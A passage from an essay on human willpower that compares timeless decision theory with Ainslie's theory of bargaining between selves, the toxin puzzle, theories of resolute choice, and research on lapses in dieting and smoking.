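Ainslie's own theory of willpower starts from the same conflict but doesn't use TDT. His book *Breakdown of Will* describes a person as a succession of selves who bargain with one another. They can't meet, so they rely on prediction. When the present self faces a temptation, she considers what her choice will lead her to expect of herself. If she gives in, she has reason to think she will give in next time too. So she stands to lose both the benefit of refusing now and the value of all the self-control she had expected from her later selves.

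The later selves reason in the same way and know what she did. Her choice therefore sets a precedent for them, much as a court's ruling affects how people expect the next case to go. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Ainslie calls this a self-enforcing contract between selves at different times, because a self who breaks it loses the benefits she expected from the others. The explanation requires a curve like the hyperbolic one, on which distant rewards keep enough value to matter when added together. Ainslie argues that it doesn't require a separate faculty of will or parts of the brain with incompatible goals.

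He also accepts that one can't predict uniquely what such a person will do from the incentives she started with. In the example, the same treats and benefits can lead her to refuse or to eat, depending on what she believes. Suppose there is no known last week, but only the next two choices matter much to her. If she believes that refusing tonight makes her nearly certain to refuse later, and that eating makes her nearly certain to eat, the difference is well over 81 points, so she refuses and has some reason to keep believing it. If she believes that tonight's choice makes no difference, she eats. Her later selves may then do the same, and she will see nothing to suggest that she was wrong.

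This may help Holton's smoker, who had no good reason to believe that refusing one cigarette would decide whether he ever gave up. On Ainslie's account, holding that belief can help make it true, but the smoker can't acquire it just by noticing that it would be useful. One of Mowshowitz's readers suggested that thinking in terms of TDT might give a person enough evidence of her future self-control to make refusing the right choice, even if she discounts hyperbolically. On this view, the theory could help someone like Mowshowitz even if the computations in his head on different days were not really the same, provided that he expected them to give the same result and acted accordingly.

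Ainslie and TDT therefore recommend much the same behaviour, but they rely on different links between the selves. A timeless agent refuses because her later selves are making the same decision, whether or not they remember this one. In Ainslie's theory, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model, she refuses partly because they will remember. Memory complicates the case for TDT, but Ainslie's theory makes use of it, which is an advantage for people with ordinary memories. His theory also doesn't require the selves to be the same in any deep sense. They only have to take account of what the others do, as two shopkeepers might each keep prices up for as long as the other does.

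The last self is a problem for Ainslie too, since she can't set a precedent for anybody. Jeanne Peijnenburg's commentary on his work, *Shaping your past selves*, may help. She argues that an action can shape past behaviour as well as serve as a precedent for future behaviour, and that this further reduces the unwanted effects of hyperbolic discounting. One way to understand this is that what I do now can affect what my earlier acts amounted to. If I try to go 30 days without alcohol but drink on the last day, the previous 29 days were part of a failed attempt instead of a successful one. But this can only influence the last self if she cares about it. The formula for hyperbolic discounting covers only future rewards, so Peijnenburg's idea adds a new preference to it. Many people have that preference, which may be one reason they finish things.

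### Experiments on bundling

One way to test Ainslie's theory is to have people choose for a whole series at once, which he calls bundling. This should make hyperbolic discounters more patient, as it does in the three-week example. An exponential discounter's choice should stay the same, because each later week shrinks the value of both options by the same proportion. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, a study of cigarette smokers, notes that only hyperbolic discounting predicts the effect.

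Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, tested eight rats. One lever immediately gave a rat between 25 and 150 microlitres of sugar solution, and the other gave it 150 microlitres after three seconds. In some sessions each press produced one reward, and in others it produced three of the same kind, six seconds apart. The rats chose the delayed reward more often when one press determined three rewards. The difference was clearest when the immediate reward was 50, 75 or 100 microlitres, because with smaller or larger amounts nearly all the choices were the same in both conditions. The difference appeared in both halves of the experiment (p < 0.001 and p = 0.03).

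A bundled press also gave a rat three times as much sugar in total. People discount large rewards less steeply than small ones, though there is little sign of this in animals, so in human studies a larger total could look like an effect of bundling. Stein and Madden removed this problem by keeping the totals the same. They recruited 252 American adults online and offered them imaginary choices between $500 now and $1,000 later. In the other conditions they split each sum into three or nine instalments, and each instalment of the smaller sum came one interval earlier than the matching instalment of the larger one. A computer adjusted the interval until the two options seemed about equally good to the participant.

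With single payments, participants would wait an average of 266 days for the larger sum. With three instalments, they would wait 443 days for each, and with nine, 715 days. The hyperbolic formula predicts that the wait with three instalments will be about 1.5 times as long as with a single payment, and it was about 1.7 times as long. The averages didn't differ significantly from the predictions, but people varied so much that Stein and Madden couldn't show the predictions were right to within a narrow margin. The nine-instalment condition could also produce absurd offers, with final payments as much as 225 years away, although typical offers were much more reasonable.

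These experiments support the arithmetic behind bundling. They are weaker evidence about whether a person's selves cooperate, because a participant who chooses for the whole series can't take the smaller reward now and be patient later. In the table, this amounts to removing the outcomes 5.59 and 4.10, so participants only have to rank the two that remain. A dieter still has the option of eating just tonight, and has to turn it down week after week.

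The more relevant experiments only suggest to participants that their present choice is a good guide to their later ones, as Kirby and Guastello did with money. They also tried the suggestion with food, where it had a significant effect. Hofmeyr, Ainslie and two colleagues later gave the same kind of suggestion to cigarette smokers who were choosing between sums of money, and it made them significantly more patient. The systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* reports that both the smokers and Kirby and Guastello's participants became even more patient when they had to choose for the whole series.

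So thinking of a choice as predicting later ones does seem to help people. I am cautious about the size of the effect, because telling participants that their choice shows how they will always choose also hints at which choice the experimenter would admire. We also can't tell from any of these experiments whether participants thought they were setting a precedent, as Ainslie would say, or deciding for all their selves at once.

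### Changing the preferences instead

ArthurB suggested another way out: changing one's preferences so that they discount geometrically, by the same percentage for each day (exponential discounting in daily steps). He compared such a preference to a moral one, in that you don't have it to begin with, but you benefit from having it when you deal with other agents, including your own future selves.

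With geometric discounting, the conflict between the selves disappears. Suppose a reward keeps a fraction d of its value for each day of delay. The benefit is better than the treat if 10 × d² is greater than 4, which means d must be more than about 0.63. The answer is the same tonight, a week ahead and on the last evening. A person with d at 0.9 refuses every time, and one with d at 0.5 eats every time. In both cases the person's selves already agree, so they don't need TDT.

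In practice a much smaller change might be enough. The hyperbolic discounter in the example prefers the treat tonight only because her k is above 0.75. If she could lower it from 1 to 0.7, her curve would still be hyperbolic, but she would refuse on every evening, including the last. Stein and Madden cite evidence that some interventions reduce discounting and that health-related behaviour, such as smoking and eating, improves as discounting falls. This doesn't mean that people can change how they discount just by deciding to.

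Even if she could change, she might put it off. On the first evening, a change that takes effect immediately is worth 4.92 to her, while one that takes effect tomorrow is worth 5.59, because she can eat tonight and her reformed selves will refuse from then on. Next Friday she would have a similar reason to wait another week. The best time to change is therefore when no treat is within reach. A week before the first treat, she prefers to refuse all three times and gains nothing by waiting. Once she has changed, her later selves will not want to change back, so she needs to make only one good decision.

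## The toxin puzzle: keeping an intention when only time has passed

A person whose preferences never change can still find it hard to carry out an intention, or even to form one. Gregory Kavka showed this in 1983 with the toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) quotes. An eccentric billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do her no lasting harm. If at midnight tonight she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon, he will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning. She doesn't have to drink it to get the money. She may not hire a hypnotist to implant the intention, or make a side bet that would give her another reason to drink. In Holton's retelling in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, a reliable brain scanner detects whether she has the intention.

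Most people would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars. But the billionaire is paying for the intention to drink it, and by the afternoon the agent has nothing left to gain by drinking.

### What CDT and TDT recommend

Suppose she would pay $1,000 to avoid the day of illness. In the afternoon, drinking leaves her $1,000 worse off whether or not the million has arrived, so under CDT she shouldn't drink. A causal theorist would still take a pill at midnight that gave her the intention to drink, because the intention would cause her to receive a million dollars. But without the pill, she knows that she will decide against drinking in the afternoon, and presumably she can't intend to do something she is confident she won't do, so she gets nothing. In *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, Beddor concludes that it is irrational to intend to do what you know will be irrational.

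The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem with $1,000 taken off each. If the scanner finds the intention, she gets $999,000 if she drinks and $1,000,000 if she refuses. If it finds no intention, she loses $1,000 by drinking and nothing by refusing. To apply TDT, we draw a node for her decision, with one arrow to what she does in the afternoon and another to what the scanner finds at midnight. Let q be the probability that the scanner's finding matches her decision. If the node is set to "drink", her expected payoff is $1,000,000 × q − $1,000. If it is set to "refuse", her expected payoff is $1,000,000 × (1 − q). Drinking is better whenever q is above 50.05%, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem.

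The arrow to the scanner is an assumption that the puzzle doesn't guarantee. The scanner detects an intention that exists at midnight, and doesn't predict what she will do. She could sincerely intend to drink, then reconsider over lunch and pour the toxin away, and the scanner's reading would still have been correct. The payment wouldn't have depended on her afternoon decision, so both TDT and CDT would recommend not drinking. TDT recommends drinking only if the intention at midnight comes from the same computation that decides in the afternoon. This would be true if, at midnight, she settled whether to drink by working out what she would decide the next day. She would then be running the afternoon's computation in advance, much as the Predictor ran a copy of Andy.

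By the afternoon she can also check her bank balance. If she finds the million there and treats it as settled, as the dieter treated last week's refusal, drinking would only make her ill. But she could have foreseen this at midnight, so she wouldn't have formed the intention and the million wouldn't be there. Alternatively, she can ask what her balance would have been if her computation had returned "refuse". The payment depends on that computation, so the million would be missing, and she therefore drinks. Yudkowsky's four-step procedure doesn't specify at what point she should take the balance into account. This made no difference in counterfactual mugging, because the coin didn't depend on her decision. An updateless agent ignores the balance and drinks.

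Yudkowsky and his successors argue mostly from Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, so readers have to work out what their theories imply about the toxin puzzle. In the hitchhiker puzzle, as Schmied describes it in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a near-perfect predictor finds the hitchhiker dying of thirst in the desert. It will drive her to the city only if it predicts that she will pay $1,000 on arrival, and it can't force her to pay once she is there. FDT recommends paying. As in the toxin puzzle, the agent gets the benefit before she has to act. But the driver predicts the payment itself, so a sincere promise that she would later break wouldn't get her a lift. The hitchhiker puzzle therefore includes the link between the decision and the benefit that TDT has to assume in the toxin puzzle.

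### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Kavka's agent has the same preferences at midnight and in the afternoon, and only her position in time has changed. At both times she would most like the money without the illness, and she would rather have both than neither.

In a case of temptation, the agent's preferences change too. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, describes someone deciding how much television to watch in her coffee break. When the break starts, she most wants to watch one episode, and she would rather watch none than two, because after two she won't get her work done. After the first episode, she would rather watch a second than stop. If she watches it, she then wishes she had stopped after one.

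Decision theorists describe three ways of dealing with such a sequence. A naive chooser adopts the plan she likes best without asking whether she will keep to it, and reconsiders at every step. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and picks the best outcome they leave open. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan at the outset and carries it out.

| | Television | Toxin |
|---|---|---|
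| **Naive** | Two episodes | $1,000,000 and no illness |
| **Sophisticated** | No television | No money and no illness |
| **Resolute** | One episode | $1,000,000 and a day's illness |

The naive chooser does best in the toxin puzzle. She plans to drink the toxin, passes the scan, and in the afternoon sees no reason to drink it. This is awkward for anyone who judges a decision theory by how much money its followers make. But nobody can adopt naivety as a strategy, because someone who knows she will abandon the plan can't sincerely form it.

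The sophisticated chooser watches no television, although at every moment she would rather watch one episode than none. A timeless agent with the right assumptions about the scanner and her bank balance would be resolute about the toxin, and here she can be resolute about television too. Suppose her earlier self turns on the first episode only because she correctly predicts that she will stop after it. The later self wants to continue. But if her computation had returned "continue", the earlier self would have foreseen this and watched nothing, which is what the later self likes least. So as long as the later self doesn't treat the first episode as settled, she is choosing between one episode and none, and she stops. The two selves can want different things, because the earlier one only has to predict the later one accurately.

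Most temptations are different, because the tempted self gets nothing she values in return for resisting. Ulysses could have left himself untied if he had predicted that he would stay on course. But once he hears the Sirens, being untied is worth nothing to him unless he steers towards them. When a smoker wants a cigarette tonight, last week's self has given him nothing that depended on his refusing it. So TDT's solution to the toxin puzzle carries over to temptation only if an earlier self made some benefit depend on her prediction of the later self, and the later self still values it. Most dieters and smokers need another reason to keep a resolution.

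### Judging whole plans

David Gauthier and Edward McClennen defended resolute choice without mentioning computations. Gauthier thought we should judge ways of deliberating by how well they serve a person's preferences, and call an act rational if the best way of deliberating recommends it. He was thinking about David Hume's example of two farmers who would both gain by helping each other with the harvest. Farmer A's crop ripens first. If B helped him, A would gain nothing by returning the help when B's crop was ready. B foresees this and doesn't help, so each harvests alone. A would do better if he deliberated in a way that let him sincerely assure B that he would return the help.

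When the time comes to act on an assurance, Gauthier's agent compares how well she will do if she acts on it with how well she would have done if she had never given it. She should act on it unless that would leave her worse off. The same test works for intentions. Kavka's agent would have received nothing without the intention to drink, and she is still $999,000 ahead if she drinks, so she should drink. If the vial turned out to contain something that would do more than a million dollars' worth of harm, she should not drink it. The test gives her a reason to keep her intention that doesn't depend on whether she was running the same computation at midnight.

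Many philosophers doubt that it could be rational to make yourself ill after you have been paid. *On the Rationalist Solution to Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (2009) argues against the idea that a person can intend to drink the toxin because drinking it is rational, though it calls this arguably the most popular approach among philosophers.

By Gauthier's test, the television watcher should also stop after one episode, because without a resolution she would have watched nothing, and even while tempted she prefers one episode to none. Thoma objects that a way of deliberating can be best only according to some set of preferences. The farmers' preferences stay the same, but the television watcher's change, and by her new preferences the best way of deliberating lets her resolve to watch two episodes and then do it.

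Gauthier later suggested that the television watcher should follow her "vanishing point" preferences, which concern similar choices far enough away not to tempt her. Even as she reaches for the remote, she wants to watch only one episode tomorrow. Thoma grants that always resisting looks much better to her than always giving in, but argues that she would most like to deliberate in a way that makes an exception just this once. Thoma adds that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid exceptions, because it concerns only how well she pursues her ends. The argument from TDT about Holton's smoker applies here too. If she runs the same computation each day, an exception just this once isn't among her options. Gauthier's account lacks this premise about her computation, and TDT can supply it only for someone whose days are sufficiently alike.

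McClennen proposed a different standard. A person has reason to be resolute when, at every point, she thinks the outcome at least as good as what she would get by being sophisticated. One episode meets this standard because she always prefers it to none, and drinking the toxin meets it too. On this view, when her successive selves have different preferences, they should agree on a plan that meets the standard, and none of them loses by cooperating. Thoma doubts that this is cooperation. If the selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to anything. She is like a farmer who takes a break halfway through his harvest and comes back to find that a neighbour has finished it and now expects help in return. If they are one agent, she has changed her mind, and keeping the resolution is like insisting on helping a neighbour who no longer wants help.

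### Whose preferences count

Thoma's objections rest on the idea that what it is rational for a person to do now depends only on the attitudes she has now. Philosophers call this time-slice rationality, after the "time slices" into which one can divide a person's life. On this view, when a person's selves at different times disagree, the present one decides. Her past preferences and the plans she made to satisfy them carry no weight of their own.

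TDT is compatible with this. Its formula uses the utilities of the person who is choosing. A timeless agent drinks the toxin because, that afternoon, she prefers being rich and ill to being neither. She disagrees with a causal theorist only about what depends on her decision. TDT counts more outcomes as depending on a choice, but it gives no weight to preferences the chooser no longer has. It can therefore help when a person's preferences stay the same but has less to offer when they change.

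The main objection to time-slice rationality is that people who follow it can do badly by their own standards at every moment, like the sophisticated chooser who watches no television. Thoma responds by rejecting preferences as the final standard. A tempted person may be confused about what she wants. If her underlying desires still favour one episode, she should stop after one, and this doesn't require a special theory of resolutions. If her underlying desires really have changed, the arguments of Gauthier and McClennen fail as before. Thoma allows one exception, when someone's desires leave open whether one or two episodes would be better. It then makes sense to stick to one ranking to avoid ending up with no television, which is worse than one episode on both rankings.

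Someone who abandons a resolution under temptation isn't always confused. Thoma borrows an example from the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, in which a woman makes a well-informed resolution not to have an epidural, then asks for one during labour. What she wants in that moment may be a better guide to what she cares about than her resolution was. A theory that always favoured the earlier self would get this case wrong.

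Gold (2021), in *Guard against temptation*, keeps the idea that only present reasoning matters, but changes the question the present self asks. In most decision theory, that question is "What should I, now, do?" Gold thinks the present self can also ask what the person she is over time should do, and then do her part, much as a footballer can work out what the team should do and then do his share. A self who reasons like this can turn down a second biscuit even though she wants it and has reconsidered whether to eat it. In Gold's account, an intention is the plan of this team of selves, which an earlier self worked out and stored in memory so that later selves don't have to work it out again. Remembering the plan may also prompt a later self to think of herself as part of the team.

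This also gives Gold a reply to Thoma. The selves may be separate and still belong to the same person, just as citizens can disagree and still belong to one nation. Some evidence suggests that the feeling of belonging matters. In studies Gold cites, people who felt more connected to their future selves were more patient, and weakening that feeling made people less patient.

In cases of temptation, what TDT most lacks is a set of preferences that stays the same while the selves' preferences change, and Gold's account supplies one. It helps less with the toxin. If the afternoon self just follows the plan she remembers, she drinks the toxin. But if she works out again what is best for the person as a whole, she pours it away, because drinking it no longer benefits any part of her life.

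Gold also admits that instrumental rationality can't give the present self a reason to identify with the whole person. It covers only how to pursue given ends, and the present self and the whole person have different ends. Appealing to the greater benefit of a whole life would justify too much, since the same appeal might lead the present self to identify with humanity. Gold therefore looks for another kind of reason, and one candidate comes from Michael Bratman.

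### Regret, and leaving the question closed

Bratman argues that people can achieve complicated aims only because they make plans and take them seriously, which includes considering how they will see things when the plan is over. If you would regret having abandoned a plan, that counts in favour of keeping it, even against your present preference. The television watcher should stop because she will regret the second episode. The woman with the toxin won't regret pouring it away, because by the evening she will be rich, healthy and glad that she didn't drink it. Bratman therefore thinks that it is rational to keep many resolutions against temptation but irrational to drink the toxin. TDT handles the toxin more easily than temptation, while Bratman's theory handles temptation more easily.

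The difference arises because Bratman also considers a third moment, after both the plan and the act. TDT gives no weight to what a person will think then unless she already cares about it when she chooses, whereas Bratman gives her later opinion some authority over her. But it isn't obvious that she should defer to it. Bratman accepts that regret can be misguided, and the woman in labour might regret her epidural for bad reasons. In later work he appealed to an aim of governing one's own life over time. If a tempted person has this aim, anticipating regret can bring her attitudes back into line with her resolution. He thinks there are good reasons to have this aim but doesn't think rationality requires it, so someone who lacks it can give in without making a mistake.

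Holton thinks the important decision comes earlier, when the tempted person decides whether to reconsider her resolution. He distinguishes revising a resolution, which means changing it, from reconsidering it, which means suspending it while deciding whether to keep it. Someone who suspends her resolution not to smoke when a cigarette is in front of her will usually smoke it. But she can remind herself of the resolution, and even of her reasons for it, without suspending it.

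This helps with a problem about resolutions in general. It seems reasonable for a smoker to refuse this morning's cigarette if she has resolved to quit today, and to smoke it if she has resolved to quit next week. But it would be strange if she could create a reason to do something just by deciding to do it. Holton answers that the resolution gives her a reason not to reopen the question when a craving prompts her to. If she does reopen it, the resolution is only one consideration among many.

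As evidence, Holton cites Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have one cookie at any time or wait for an adult to return and have two. Children who could see the cookies were much worse at waiting, whether they saw the one or the two. Those who waited longest covered their eyes, sang or talked to themselves, and one took a nap. Holton thinks the sight of a cookie makes a child reconsider. It could also make her want it more, so the experiments don't show that refusing to reconsider is a separate skill.

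Holton separates the question of what the woman in the toxin puzzle should do if she reconsiders from the question of whether she should reconsider at all. If she reconsiders in the afternoon, she should revise her intention and not drink. Whether she should reconsider is harder to say. She now has the money, so the intention has served its purpose, which is normally a good reason to reconsider. But when she formed it, she expected that she would later want to avoid the illness, and that desire is now prompting her to reconsider. Holton doubts that she could settle this by reflection, because asking herself whether to reconsider is already a way of reconsidering. She needs a habit of not reopening such questions, and hardly anyone faces enough toxin puzzles to form one. If a perverse god gave food and shelter only to people who intended to undergo pointless suffering later, parents would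 raise their children to keep such intentions without reconsidering them, which Holton thinks would be perfectly rational.

Holton's account adds an option that TDT leaves out. A timeless agent reruns her computation at every temptation and relies on getting the same answer. Holton's agent uses the old answer without rerunning the computation, so it matters less that she is now tired or wants something else. This suits people whose answers change under pressure, but they still need a way to keep from rerunning it. Gold points out that Holton offers a person no help once she has reopened the question. Merely remembering that she made a resolution also gives her grounds to suspect that her judgement has since changed, which makes it odd to go on as if it hadn't. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) raises a related problem for the view that a resolution includes a second intention or desire that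 protects the first. Temptation makes the reasons for giving in very vivid, and it is unclear why the second intention or desire should withstand them any better than the first.

### Loyalty to a past self

More recently, Schmied has suggested that supporters of FDT should present it as a theory of commitment, which would defend such choices without calling them rational in the ordinary sense. Almost everyone accepts that binding yourself in advance can be useful. If a blackmailer will threaten you only if he predicts that you would pay, you should commit to not paying, if you can. Schmied's "great commitment" extends this to every case. You commit now to doing, from now on, whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. According to Schmied, this leads to the same choices as FDT, but the agent makes them out of something like loyalty to her past self. She would drink the toxin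 because she had committed to it, even though she would rather not.

Schmied tests this on a version of an example by the philosopher Will MacAskill. A predictor, now long dead, left a woman two transparent boxes, and she must take one. The right-hand box will cover her living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The predictor put a bomb in the left-hand box if it predicted that she would take the right-hand box on seeing a bomb in the left. Otherwise, it left the left-hand box empty. Its error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She sees a bomb, but beforehand she would have accepted such a tiny risk of death to avoid the cleaning, so her commitment requires her to take the left-hand box and burn to death. Schmied thinks that we can at least understand this as an act of loyalty, and that whether anyone could do it is an empirical question.

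Under the proposal, someone trying to keep a resolution no longer has to believe that she and her past self are running the same computation, because she can be loyal to someone quite unlike her. But a good reason to make a commitment may not be a good reason to keep it. In an example of Derek Parfit's, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but that doesn't make what he does under its influence rational. Kavka's agent is in a similar position in the afternoon. She can't justify her loyalty by the million dollars, because she would keep the money even if she were disloyal.

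Schmied's committed agent would hate herself if she betrayed her past self, which may be a better reason to drink. If she would pay more than $1,000 to avoid that feeling, she prefers drinking the toxin to pouring it away. Drinking is then the right choice under CDT too, and since she knows this at midnight, she can form the intention and collect the money. So loyalty can work, but only by giving her a preference that the person in Kavka's puzzle doesn't have. That preference also has to be strong enough when she has to act. Someone who badly wants a cigarette may care very little, for the next ten minutes, about what her past self would think of her.

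An agent may also have several past selves who disagree. A smoker who resolved in January to quit, and in March to allow himself one cigarette after dinner, can't keep both resolutions. If he follows whatever it would have been good to commit himself to, he still has to decide whether to judge that by his January preferences or his March ones, which lead to different choices.

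## A missed gym session and the lapses that follow

Someone who plans to go to the gym after work feels tired and goes home instead. She has been using TDT to keep to her plan, by believing that whatever she decides tonight, she will decide on every similar night. Now that she has stayed home, the same belief implies that she will skip the gym on every similar night.

A LessWrong reader raised this problem in a comment on a post by the blogger alkjash about applying TDT to human beings. In a popular version of the idea, each act makes you more the kind of person who acts that way, which can put so much weight on every act that choosing becomes agonising. After one missed session, you may start to see yourself as someone who doesn't go to the gym, which makes going harder. Many people also treat exercise as a moral matter, so they may conclude that they are bad or useless. The reader compared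 this to the all-or-nothing thinking common in depression, and thought that many people stuck in it first need the opposite lesson, which is to read nothing more into a single missed session.

The objection depends on TDT's premise applying to lapses as well as refusals. If I will decide next time as I decide now, then one refusal is worth as much as a whole series of refusals, which is why a small pleasure tonight can't outweigh it. But by the same premise, one lapse does as much harm as a whole series of lapses. That gives me a reason to refuse before I choose, but once I have lapsed, it becomes a gloomy prediction that I will keep lapsing. A threat of guilt has the same drawback, because it is useful while it keeps someone from lapsing but only makes her feel guilty once she has.

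Taken literally, the premise gives her no way to return to going regularly. If tonight's computation is the same as last night's, she will stay at home again. If remembering last night changes the computation, she may go, but then going tonight doesn't determine what she will do tomorrow.

Discouragement can make the prediction of further lapses come true even if its premise is false. In a failure cascade, each lapse lowers a person's expectation of keeping her rule, which makes the next lapse more likely. The self-prediction that sustains willpower in Ainslie's theory can therefore also undermine it. Ainslie discusses both outcomes in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure* (2009) and uses the same process to explain addiction in *Breakdown of will* (2001).

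### How one lapse can end a diet

In the three-week example, a little doubt about whether she will refuse later might be enough to make the dieter eat tonight, though the numbers are only illustrative. Eating every time is worth 4.77 to her. Refusing tonight and eating later is worth 4.10, and refusing later as well adds 0.82. Suppose she is sure that if she eats tonight, her later selves will eat too, and that if she refuses, they will refuse with probability p. Refusing tonight is then worth 4.10 + 0.82p, which exceeds 4.77 only if p is above about 0.81.

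She thinks there is a 90% chance that she is a reliable dieter, who keeps the rule on 95% of evenings, and a 10% chance that she is an unreliable one, who keeps it on 40%. So her probability of keeping the rule on any given evening is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 0.90. She uses this as her estimate of p, so she plans to refuse.

But when the first evening comes, she eats. A reliable dieter eats on 5% of evenings and an unreliable one on 60%. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, the chance that she is reliable falls from 90% to (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6), or 43%. Her probability of keeping the rule on a given evening falls to 0.64. Suppose her diet has no known end, and on each evening only the next two choices matter much to her. The table shows the results for different records.

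| Her record so far | Expectation of keeping the rule | Better choice tonight, by her own sums |
|---|---|---|
| No evenings yet | 0.90 | Refuse |
| One lapse | 0.64 | Eat |
| One lapse, one refusal | 0.75 | Eat |
| One lapse, two refusals | 0.84 | Refuse |
| Two lapses | 0.43 | Eat |

Two refusals would bring her back above the threshold, but by her own calculation she now has no reason to make even the first. If she eats because of that calculation, she learns nothing about herself, since a reliable dieter who had made the same calculation would have eaten too, so her estimate should stay at 0.64. If she overlooks this and counts the evening as a second lapse, her estimate drops to 0.43. In both cases she keeps eating, and nothing happens that could change her mind.

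The order of the evenings does not affect the calculation. If she had refused twice before the lapse, her expectation after it would also have been 0.84, and she would have carried on. Five earlier refusals would have kept her going through two lapses in a row. A lapse is therefore most likely to make her give up at the start, when she has few or no refusals to offset it. This is a reason not to begin a diet when lapses are likely, such as the week before Christmas.

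After an early lapse, she needs something other than these sums to get her to refuse twice. An easier evening might be enough. With p at 0.64, she would refuse if the treat were worth 3.8 to her instead of 4. But turning down a stale doughnut is weaker evidence of reliability than turning down a fresh one. If reliable dieters refuse on 99% of easy evenings and unreliable ones on 80%, she needs seven such refusals instead of two. A commitment contract could also get her through two hard evenings, and if she signs it a week ahead, she will prefer to refuse regardless of what her later selves do. But she may then attribute her refusals to the contract and be no more confident about evenings without one. She could instead take Holton's advice and not redo the sums.

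### Dieters who have already had a milkshake

A well-known line of experiments seems to show people giving up in this way within an afternoon. In *Restrained and unrestrained eating*, Herman and Mack (1975) divided people of normal weight into restrained eaters, who habitually limit what they eat, and unrestrained eaters. They gave both groups a preload, a fixed serving (often a milkshake) that people have before they can eat freely, and varied its size. After a larger preload, unrestrained eaters ate less, presumably because they were fuller, but restrained eaters ate more.

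The natural explanation is that the preload broke their diets and they stopped trying. But the experimenter had chosen the preload, so eating it was hardly evidence that they were unreliable. A timeless agent in their position would have learned nothing from it about what her own computation returns. If they gave up anyway, it may have been because they thought the day was already lost, not because they doubted themselves. Once someone is over her daily limit, eating more can't break it again until tomorrow. That would be a weakness of daily limits, which a different rule could avoid. Herman and Mack suspected a more physical cause, that restrained eaters were deprived because they were below the weight their bodies tend towards.

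*Perceived caloric content of a preload and disinhibition among restrained eaters* (2008) reports a more direct test of the natural explanation, that restrained eaters overeat because they believe they have broken their diets. The experimenters gave people milkshakes with the same number of calories, but told some that the milkshakes were high in calories and others that they were low. Restrained eaters overate in both groups, and the difference between the groups wasn't significant. If the explanation were right, those who were told "low" should have overeaten less, unless they thought that any milkshake breaks a diet.

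People who are currently dieting may behave quite differently. Lowe (1995), in *Restrained eating and dieting*, found that current dieters ate less after a high-calorie preload than without one, confirming a result he and two colleagues published in 1991. When he told them that the high-calorie preload was low in calories, they ate an intermediate amount. Their beliefs about the calories therefore mattered, but they seem to have used them to make up for the extra food. These participants were the most like Mowshowitz, because they had a diet to keep to, and they did the opposite of what the objection predicts.

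The evidence is unsettled. *Do restrained eaters show increased BMI, food craving and disinhibited eating?* notes that some researchers have failed to replicate the preload effect, and that restraint may result from overeating instead of causing it. *Flexible or rigid control of eating scale* (2025) still treats the effect as established, and lists moods, alcohol and mental effort among the other things that lead dieters to overeat. A dieter who has drunk wine or is concentrating on a hard task hasn't necessarily broken any rule, so if she overeats too, breaking a rule may matter less than being distracted from it.

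### The first drink or cigarette after quitting

Research on addiction covers lapses that people chose themselves, over longer periods. *Relapse Prevention*, an overview of the psychologist Alan Marlatt's model, distinguishes a lapse from a relapse. A drinker lapses the first time he breaks his resolution to abstain, and relapses when he abandons the resolution or returns to uncontrolled drinking. Studies of various addictions have found that a lapse makes relapse much more likely but not inevitable.

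The drinker seems more likely to give up on quitting if he decides that he has no willpower and will never be able to stop than if he thinks he failed to cope with one risky situation. Blaming himself may also make him feel guilty, and he may drink to escape the guilt. Psychologists call this reaction the abstinence violation effect.

Anyone who takes TDT's premise literally will explain a lapse in the more dangerous way, as the result of something stable in them that will produce the same choice whenever the situation recurs. That explanation may not itself cause relapses, because a drinker who says he has no willpower may be right. His lapse and his relapse would then have a common cause, as the craving and the money do in Yudkowsky's soda example. Yong, Borland and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the role of cessation fatigue in smoking relapse*, suggest another possible cause, that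 former smokers get tired of the effort of staying off cigarettes. They thought this fatigue might predict relapse better than the smokers' confidence or the strength of their urges.

When a former smoker relapses after one cigarette, the cause may be largely physical. *Neuroadaptation in Nicotine Addiction* gives a 95% chance that a former smoker who smokes a single cigarette will relapse. In its model, the nicotine reduces his craving at first, but his brain then undoes the changes it had made while he wasn't smoking, and the craving returns almost as strongly as when he quit. He could therefore relapse even if he attached no importance to the lapse. The 95% figure doesn't measure the effect of the cigarette alone, because it includes people who were about to relapse anyway. But a former smoker who believes the cigarette causes even half of that risk has a good causal reason to refuse it,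 without appealing to TDT.

The belief that one lapse leads to all the rest also has benefits. *Vaping as an alternative to smoking relapse following brief lapse* reports interviews with people who had replaced cigarettes with vaping. Some were convinced that a single cigarette would put them straight back to smoking, because it had on earlier attempts to quit, and this conviction helped them stay off cigarettes.

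Such a belief might prevent some lapses but make the remaining ones worse. Suppose it cuts someone's chance of lapsing from 50% to 30%, but raises the chance that a lapse becomes a relapse from 60% to 95%. Her overall chance of relapse falls only from 30% to 28.5%, so the belief barely helps her. These percentages are invented, and I don't know of any study that measures both effects in the same people.

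### Claiming less

The reader who raised the problem suggested saying only that a decision today makes the same decision more likely in similar situations later. This is closer to the truth, and someone who has missed one session can believe it without despair. It also fits TDT, which Yudkowsky designed to represent uncertainty about correlated computations.

But it weakens the reason to refuse as well as the reason to despair. On the first evening, the dieter's sums favoured refusing only because she was sure that eating tonight would mean eating later. If she drops that assumption and treats tonight as a test of her reliability, refusing raises her expectation of keeping the rule from 0.90 to 0.93, and eating lowers it to 0.64. The difference is 29 percentage points, but she needs 81 unless she takes at least 17 later weeks into account. So she eats on the first evening and never starts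 the diet. By TDT's standards, even 29 points is too many, because the difference comes from evidence about what sort of dieter she already was, which her choice doesn't affect.

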